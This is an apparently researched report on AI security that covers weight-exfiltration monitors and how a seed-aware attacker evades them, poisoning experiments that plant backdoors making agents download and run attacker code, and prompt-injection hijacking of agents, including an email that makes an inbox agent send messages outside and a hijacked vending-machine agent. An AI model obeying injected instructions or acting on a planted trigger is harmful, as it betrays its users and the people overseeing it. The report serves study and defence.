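Checking a response also takes less compute than generating it, because the trusted server can read a finished response in a single pass and only needs to check a random sample. The scheme has apparently had some use outside the laboratory, since the paper's acknowledgements mention insights from "implementing the proposed scheme in real-world settings".

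The paper's abstract says that fewer than one in 100 tokens are falsely flagged, while the body gives a rate of one in 10,000. For a service writing a billion tokens a day, that would mean up to ten million false flags a day at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. Either number is too many for people to investigate one by one, and Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine flags into an alarm.

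*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses that problem. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The 2026 paper's monitor keeps a running score, which rises when a response contains a mismatch that rounding rarely causes and falls otherwise. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The method guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the traffic and the serving software stay like those used to calibrate it.

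Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses for each test. It raised no false alarms and always caught an attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. In the same comparison, the 2025 method raised alarms on nearly every harmless stream and missed this attacker completely. The 2025 paper had left its alarm rule unfinished, however, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues completed it by raising the alarm at the first token the method classed as dangerous. A more forgiving threshold might have done better.

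An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because he can limit the hidden data to places where rounding could plausibly have changed the word. The monitor still caught him on two of the models when he sent data fast enough, but on Qwen3-30B it never caught him within 250 responses, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token.

That rate is too slow for stealing a large model. With 200,000 accounts each drawing ten pages of text a day, a thief would need more than 30 years to move a trillion-parameter model, even one compressed to half a bit per parameter. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in fewer than 9,000 tokens, or a few long answers. If a thief with that key could copy an encrypted backup from somewhere less well guarded, he might not need to smuggle out the weights through the model's answers.

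### Working out parameters from answers

A customer without access to the server may still learn something about a model's weights by querying the model. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues recovered the exact weights of a simple classifier this way. It was unclear whether this could work on a commercial language model until *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that it could recover part of one.

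Carlini and colleagues targeted a language model's final layer, which turns the model's internal state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the list, so the scores can't vary freely. With enough sets of scores, an outsider can work out the list's length and then the layer itself. For under $20 in queries, the team recovered the complete final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also found the length of the list for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000.

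The attack worked only because the interfaces let customers see token probabilities or adjust the scores. Carlini and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

Researchers have since learned more about models from their answers, but mostly facts about the models rather than their weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of 25 types of attack on model services, describes a tool called LLMmap that identified which of 42 model versions was behind an application with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. It also describes other researchers who got commercial systems to reveal the hidden instructions their operators had given them. An attacker could use this information to decide what to do next, but not to run a copy of the model.

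A model's final layer is much easier to recover than the rest because it produces the scores directly. Deeper layers affect the scores only through many further calculations, each of which mixes the effects of millions of weights. For a rival who wants the model's abilities, distillation is a much easier way to use the same answers.

### Attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a chip is using them. On a rented server, a program called the hypervisor runs many customers' virtual machines side by side, and it can normally read their memory. A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory with keys the hypervisor never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia extends this protection to its AI chips and the links between them, so weights stay protected throughout. Before sending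 anything secret, the owner of the weights asks for an attestation, a signed report that the machine is genuine and running the expected software.

Researchers have published several ways around this since 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's memory and its processor and monitors the encrypted traffic. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general name for protected areas of this kind.) The device was built from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

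The weakness is that the memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn to recognise values without decrypting them (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). An older Intel design for consumer machines avoided this, but Intel dropped it, partly because it was slow. Fixing the server version requires new hardware.

Chuang and colleagues used this device to extract the key that Intel machines use to prove they are genuine, from machines Intel rated fully up to date. They could then sign attestation reports for computers with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different machine as their own. This may be the most worrying result for a developer, because a thief doesn't have to break into a protected machine. The developer could check the forged report, find nothing wrong and send the thief the weights.

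The manufacturers do not dispute the findings. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks fall outside what the product promises to stop and that it will not release a fix. Intel (2025) also considers such attacks out of scope. That position is reasonable if the owner of the weights also controls the building and checks who enters. It is less reassuring for a company renting computing power abroad, and IAPS expects many AI data centres to be built outside the West, where it thinks they will be especially vulnerable.

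*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device that makes the physical part much easier. It costs $159 in parts, takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's normal speed. It drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were current. After one short visit to install it, an attacker who controls the server's software can do everything else remotely. Technicians, couriers and police with a warrant could all get the necessary physical access. On Intel's system, the researchers read a protected machine's memory and forged attestation reports. Intel's stronger memory-integrity setting would stop an attacker from reading a victim's memory, but not from forging a report for the attacker's own machine. AMD's system is less affected, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

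Other attacks don't require physical access, so manufacturers can't call them out of scope on that ground. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used only software to extract a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors. The chip derives the keys that prove its identity from this secret. Two more attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines became public in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) redirects traffic inside the processor while the machine starts up, which keeps some protections from switching on and lets the attacker read and change protected memory and forge reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected machine has left in the processor's cache, its small, fast memory. According to Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* in The Hacker News, both attacks need control of the hypervisor, and Mior also needs control of the BIOS, the software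 that starts the server. Confidential computing assumes that an attacker already has this control, so these two failures are harder to excuse than the physical ones.

None of these demonstrations copied a large model's weights out of an Nvidia chip. They mostly exposed memory and keys on the ordinary processor beside it. An earlier attack, HyperTheft, extracted model weights in 2024 by observing encrypted memory, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. Nvidia's protections may be stronger, or researchers may have studied them less. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, very complex and hard for outsiders to inspect.

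Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who still ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security. Even with these flaws, it makes more work for a thief who already controls the server, and sometimes the thief must send someone to the building that houses it.

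### Getting to the server

Nearly all of this work assumes that the attacker already has inside access. Brown and colleagues do not study the original break-in. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief fully controls the server that answers users, and they leave out stolen disks and weights uploaded through a developer's laptop. The attacks on confidential computing require control of the host's software, and some also require physical access to the server. Extraction through queries is the exception, since anyone with an account can try it, but it has yielded the least.

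The 83% in the compression scenario is the chance that an attacker who has already gained access completes the theft. If only one attempt in twenty gains access, the overall chance is about 4%. Nobody has a good estimate of the chance of gaining access, and laboratory work can't supply one, because it depends on passwords, staff, suppliers and luck at a particular company. Brown and colleagues also leave out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers, which a watchful company might notice.

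The calculations are more useful to defenders, who can assume that an intruder will get in and estimate how long they have to find him. At 10 megabits per second, copying out a compressed trillion-parameter model would take between 14 hours and a day and a half. Knowing whether intruders do get in requires evidence from real incidents, which IAPS notes most AI companies don't have to report.

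## Experiments on poisoning, deceiving and hijacking AI systems

An attacker who wants a copy of a model's weights usually has to break into the developer's network first. Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection often don't require a break-in, because the attacker can post text on the web, paint a truck or send an email and wait for an AI system to process it. Researchers can also test these attacks without a company's help, so they have published far more experiments on them than on theft.

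### Planting a backdoor through training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. If a few hundred documents contain an odd phrase that is always followed by nonsense, the model learns to connect the two in the same way that it learns to connect France with Paris. The phrase is now the backdoor's trigger, and because ordinary text never contains it, the model's other behaviour hardly changes.

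Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is a huge amount of text, so the threat looked impractical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest of these saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or double the standard amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.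 Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

The poisoned documents trained the models to write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which is low for ordinary prose and high for improbable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 were not enough for the attack to succeed.

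At the standard ratio, the poisoned share of a training set is

share = (N × L) / (20 × P)

where N is the number of poisoned documents, L their average length (1,680 tokens) and P the number of parameters. For 250 documents the top line comes to 420,000 tokens. The smallest model's training set had 12 billion tokens, so the share was 0.0035%. For the largest, with 260 billion tokens, it was 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model.

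Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. They saw the same pattern with other behaviours. In one test, a 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from English to German when the trigger appeared. In another, they taught a chat model to comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference.

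A foreign intelligence service would probably have little use for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. The German backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean text. The team did not test whether backdoors survive the post-training that turns a raw model into a product.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor and did put the models through post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a program from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without touching the model again. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker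 would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing the name of a particular company, which the victim's own computer would supply.

The largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was the company's name. Post-training on clean data barely changed this rate. The figure somewhat overstates the attack's reliability, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, an 8% chance per try would be enough to reach 92.7%. The rare string worked on 10.5% of prompts. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as clean models on ability tests. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the company's name as the trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one.

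That result took 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The 250-document figure therefore does not apply to a backdoor that takes control of a computer. Nobody has shown whether the number needed for such a backdoor stays constant as the training set grows.

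The documents also have to reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of doing so. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant about 190,000 comments to get 250 documents into the set, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting. Getting 500,000 documents in would take about 385 million comments, and a campaign of that size would be much harder to hide.

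Filtering the training data may not remove the poison. The filters that Graf and colleagues examined judge a page's quality, and planted comments did not seem to lower its score. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Fake transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger, which a filter might recognise, had a success rate of only 3.2% for the company's name. Ordinary prose that mentioned the rule as a fact is harder to filter, and it had a success rate of 92.7%.

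Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should control what the agent can do by running it in an isolated environment, screening its commands, and asking a person before it does anything risky. This is sensible advice, since the attack has to end in an action that somebody can block, but they did not test it. Finding a backdoor in a finished model is difficult because the defender has to search for an unknown trigger. The US intelligence research agency IARPA set up its TrojAI programme to work on this problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes defences against poisoning and backdoors among the many that later attacks have broken.

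### Fooling a detector

An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and calculates a score for each possible answer. For small changes to an image, the change in a score is roughly a weighted sum:

change in score ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the image, and gᵢ, called the gradient, is how strongly the score reacts to that number. Suppose the attacker may change each number by at most ε and wants the score of the correct answer to drop. The best choice is to move every number by ε in whichever direction lowers the score:

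δᵢ = −ε × sign(gᵢ)

The score then falls by ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

This works because an image contains so many numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose that changing any one of them by one brightness step out of 255 moves the score by 0.0001. If all the numbers change at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score moves by about 0.04. If the changes all push the same way, the score falls by about 15, which would overturn a lead of five points, yet a person would see no difference between the two pictures.

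An attacker needs the weights to calculate the gradient, which is another reason to steal them. Without the weights, an attacker can develop the attack on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target.

An attacker cannot adjust every pixel in an enemy drone's camera, so for physical attacks researchers use a patch, a printed pattern that covers a small area but can look like anything. They use a computer to search for a pattern that lowers the detector's score across many images, with simulated changes in angle, size and lighting, and then print it.

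Tests of printed patches on overhead imagery have produced conflicting results. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes patches that worked against a car detector, including a design that lies beside the car instead of on it. The results depended on lighting, weather, season and distance, but the researchers concluded that such attacks are a realistic threat. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patches tested in a desert were "entirely ineffective", and the researchers suggested that people may have overstated the danger.

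*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) combines digital and physical tests. The researchers pasted photographs of their patches into existing aerial images, and some targets disappeared completely from the detector's output. The patches also worked on most targets when the researchers photographed scale-model aircraft from several angles and distances. These photographs were taken through much less air than photographs of real aircraft taken from a plane.

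Much of the difficulty of using adversarial patches at a distance comes from simple geometry. A patch one metre square covers about 100 pixels if each pixel shows 10 centimetres of ground. At 30 centimetres per pixel, roughly what the best commercial satellites offer, it covers 11, which leaves almost no room for a pattern. Doubling a drone's height with the same camera cuts the number of pixels to a quarter. A camera tilted 60 degrees from the vertical sees a flat patch shortened to half its length. Haze and fog also wash out the printed colours.

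The 2021 study found that simulating bad weather while searching for a patch's pattern did not make the patch work better in such weather, even in purely digital tests. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

I would not read too much into the failures, since these researchers may just not have found the right pattern. But a drone captures a vehicle in many frames. If a patch hid a truck in 80% of frames, and the frames were independent, the detector would miss it ten frames in a row only 11% of the time. Consecutive frames look alike, so the true chance is higher, but the patch still has to keep working while the drone moves.

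Nasr and colleagues write that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break image defences published at the leading conferences. The main exception is adversarial training, in which the developer generates fresh attacks against the model throughout training and teaches it to answer them correctly. The model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images, and the training protects mostly against the kind of image change it included. GARD, a programme run by the Department of Defense's research agency, DARPA, funded work on defences of this sort. The overhead tests above include no reported results for a detector hardened against patches, so they don't show how well patches would work against one.

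### Hijacking an agent

The model inside an agent receives one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent's tools have returned. Markers separate the parts, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others, but clever wording can overcome this training. Suppose a user asks for a summary of her inbox, and one email contains a line asking for last month's messages to go to an outside address. When the agent opens the emails, that line becomes part of the model's input. If the model treats it as an instruction, it calls the email tool, the software sends the messages with the user's permissions, and the agent then writes a normal-looking summary.

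In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an influential test of hijacking, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It used AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tested them on tasks they had held back, where the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the three simulated workplaces that the team had not used to develop them.

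CAISI also repeated its attacks, which raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each task had had a 57% chance of success on every attempt, 25 attempts would have made success nearly certain, so the attacks must have failed repeatedly on some tasks. It was easy to get the agent to download and run a malicious script, but much harder to get it to carry out a long plan to steal files and demand a ransom. The script may be enough for an attacker, who can do the rest himself once it is running.

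Public red-teaming contests, which invite people to attack a system to find its weaknesses, collect attacks from many more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long contest in 2025 that gathered 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the contest's attacks, and these made every agent they tested break its rules nearly 100% of the time. The 3% rate is lower because it includes everyone's failed experiments, whereas a real attacker would reuse what worked.

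The security company Gray Swan ran a later contest in which participants also had to hide the attack from the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% of attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. Successes rose in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the rates might differ somewhat in normal use.

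CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some attacks worked on several companies' models. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against the most robust model they can rent, then try it on whatever model the target uses.

The contest now runs in repeated rounds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 with CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest site with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

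### Defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in the published results. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, with a program or a person repeatedly revising an attack based on how the defended system responded. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

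A defence called prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't forget it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against this defence, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One adapted attack presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so reminding the agent of the user's request did not help. More than 500 people also joined an online contest against the defences, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

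Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, on the principle that a defence should hold against the strongest opponent. States would go to this trouble even if few criminals would, and once somebody has found an attack that works, others can copy it without repeating the work. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports attacks that broke all eight of the prompt-injection defences tested.

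Developers now mostly train their models against attacks, but training on more attacks doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model separately on attacks from two automated tools, one of which had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, which hijacked up to 47.5% of its tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other model. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. The test used only 40 tasks, but the larger collection gave worse results in three of the four set-ups.

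The same researchers built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the hard tasks, a much smaller rise than Nasr and colleagues found. The agent still did its ordinary work, whereas an agent protected by a filter that discarded suspicious documents finished only 16% of its tasks under attack.

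OpenAI has done this on a far larger scale by training a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models while they learned to resist, as Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains. In a copy of the Gray Swan contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut a price to 50 cents, list an expensive new item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

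OpenAI uses these attacks to train the models it releases. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer of 2026, fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which are typed straight to the model. That rate is weak evidence of how the model would fare against other attackers, because it had trained against GPT-Red. The Decoder reports that stronger injections succeed about 3.8% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, the routes that real attackers would usually use against an agent.

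### How well current agents resist

The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks from its early 2026 contests across 37 scenarios. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
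| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen, where the rate was 4.1% after 15 attempts. It was nearly immune when it used tools or wrote code.

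This is a big improvement. In November 2025, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% of the time with ten, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those figures come from a different benchmark, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly, but the benchmark alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

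Anthropic's figures describe attacks that people wrote for other models. Anthropic reported results only for models that were not targets in the contests, because targeted models usually do worse. An attacker who spent weeks on Fable 5.1 itself would presumably exceed the 1% success rate. For Opus 5, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and rose to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had updated its attacks. However, the Claude models ran without the extra protection against prompt injection that Anthropic builds into its products. In July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of browser tests without that protection and in none of 129 scenarios with it.

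PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says its own benchmark is the only one known to have hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*). The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but even a model that resists every public test may be vulnerable to attacks no one has tried.

Low success rates matter because attacks are easy to repeat. An email that hijacks an agent 0.1% of the time would hijack one agent on average if sent to 1,000 inboxes. That is a modest gain for a criminal but a poor result for an intelligence service that needs one particular official's files.

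### From the laboratory to the field

Most of these experiments give the attacker more knowledge or access than a real attacker would have. Participants in the Gray Swan contest could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single exchange, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents straight into the training set. Patch designers usually start with a copy of the detector, which an enemy would first have to steal or imitate.

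Other features of the tests make attacks look harder than they are. Contest participants had to succeed in one turn, while a real attacker can send a second email that builds on the reply to the first. Researchers also work for weeks or months, while a state can keep trying for years. I don't think anyone can say which of these errors is larger, and the answer probably differs between families of attack. An attacker can try out a prompt injection on the same commercial model the target uses, so laboratory tests of prompt injection are fairly close to real conditions. Tests of evasion are much further from them.

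Real attackers also have easier options. The criminals and insiders who have targeted AI companies so far have mostly planted ordinary malicious code in shared software or stolen files. Anyone who can insert malicious code into a library that thousands of developers install has little reason to plant 190,000 comments and wait months for someone to train a model on them. Poisoning makes more sense for a patient attacker who can't get in any other way, or who wants the same flaw in every copy of a model. Prompt injection is the most likely of the three to become routine, since it costs about as much as a phishing email and researchers have already shown it working against commercial products.

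Military systems are the hardest to judge because outsiders rarely get to test them. The overhead experiments used car detectors built on public images. A military drone may also carry an infrared camera or radar, and a pattern printed for visible light may not affect either. Or it may have a cheap camera and run a small model that nobody has hardened against attack. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to attack battlefield AI as an enemy would, but the Department of Defense has good reason to keep the results secret, since enemies could exploit any weakness it published.

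## Theft, breaches and attacks on the public record

As of early December 2026, no company, court or government had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen the weights of a frontier model. Thieves have taken designs for AI data centres, customers' files and some unfinished models from a smaller company. Attackers have tampered with the software that AI developers use, and propagandists have published material that chatbots then repeat. Outsiders can check the cases against insiders and criminals fairly well, because courts and victims have published details, but they can check much less of what governments say about each other.

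### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His work gave him access to confidential designs for the company's supercomputing data centres. According to the original indictment, he uploaded material to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He allegedly pasted it into a notes application on his company laptop and saved it as PDF files before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

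The first indictment against the former Google engineer covered more than 500 files, and the second, in 2025, covered more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They would help someone build a data centre for training AI models, but the department does not list any model's weights among the secrets.

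Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a start-up in China. By early 2023 he was founding his own company there, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Google did not know about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look as though he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

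Google caught him late and partly by luck. According to the indictment, the company noticed in early December 2023 that he was uploading more files, this time from China. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. He resigned on 26 December. A few days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, so it locked his laptop, searched its network records and found the year of earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home in January 2024.

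Police arrested him that March on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). In February 2025 prosecutors divided the stolen material into seven categories and charged him with one count of trade secret theft and one count of economic espionage for each. The trial lasted 11 days and the jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. The Justice Department called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

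On 20 August, less than seven months after that conviction, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, or knew he would, when he took the files between May 2022 and April 2023. The prosecution's best evidence on this point included his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he proposed to improve China's computing infrastructure, but he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads. The judge thought the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

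The seven trade secret convictions stood. Ding faced up to ten years on each, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, and his lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) also reports a $25,000 fine. The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

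Citing only the January verdict therefore overstates what the courts have found. Ding stole from Google and hoped to profit in China, but no court finding that he stole for the Chinese government still stands. Companies may find the theft itself more worrying. Ding copied files out of Google for almost a year, using methods the judge called feeble. He uploaded them to a cloud service that Google itself ran, and the company took about 18 months from the first upload to notice.

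### Other insiders and intruders

The charge that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder in a conference room remains an allegation. Other disputes over insiders are between American companies and involve no foreign government. In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI.

In 2023 an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed their work, but not into the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023, and the public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. OpenAI was quicker to disclose a breach in November 2025 at Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how developers used its website. The intruder took names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords or payment details, according to ITPro's *OpenAI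 hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers.

Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open-weight models for more than 10,000 business customers, was breached twice in 2026. On 6 October it discovered that somebody was using internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. On 23 October attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted its research machines, and a day later they reached Fireworks' development machines and ran their own programs there. The second breach exposed tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to a person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

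Fireworks linked the first breach to a known criminal group that wanted money. Google's security researchers use the term LLMjacking for attacks in which criminals steal a business's credentials for an AI model and resell the access, leaving the business with the bill. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that such attacks have run up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and as much as $1 million in total at some organisations. The thieves in those cases are stealing computing time and do not need the model's file.

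Fireworks' customers then had breaches too. Uber lost driver's licence details for at least 16,236 drivers. According to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, Uber had set up alerts on the storage the thieves used, but the thieves had valid credentials and no alert went off. Notion, which makes software for organising documents, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and stopped serving open-weight models through it.

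### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed theft of frontier weights as of December 2025. The closest case since then was also at Fireworks. ITPro reports that intruders accessed "incomplete model weights and datasets" belonging to a limited number of customers, and Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* also lists customers' weights among the compromised material. Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, so these were most likely customers' unfinished adaptations of models that anyone can download. Nobody has suggested that the stolen material included a frontier model.

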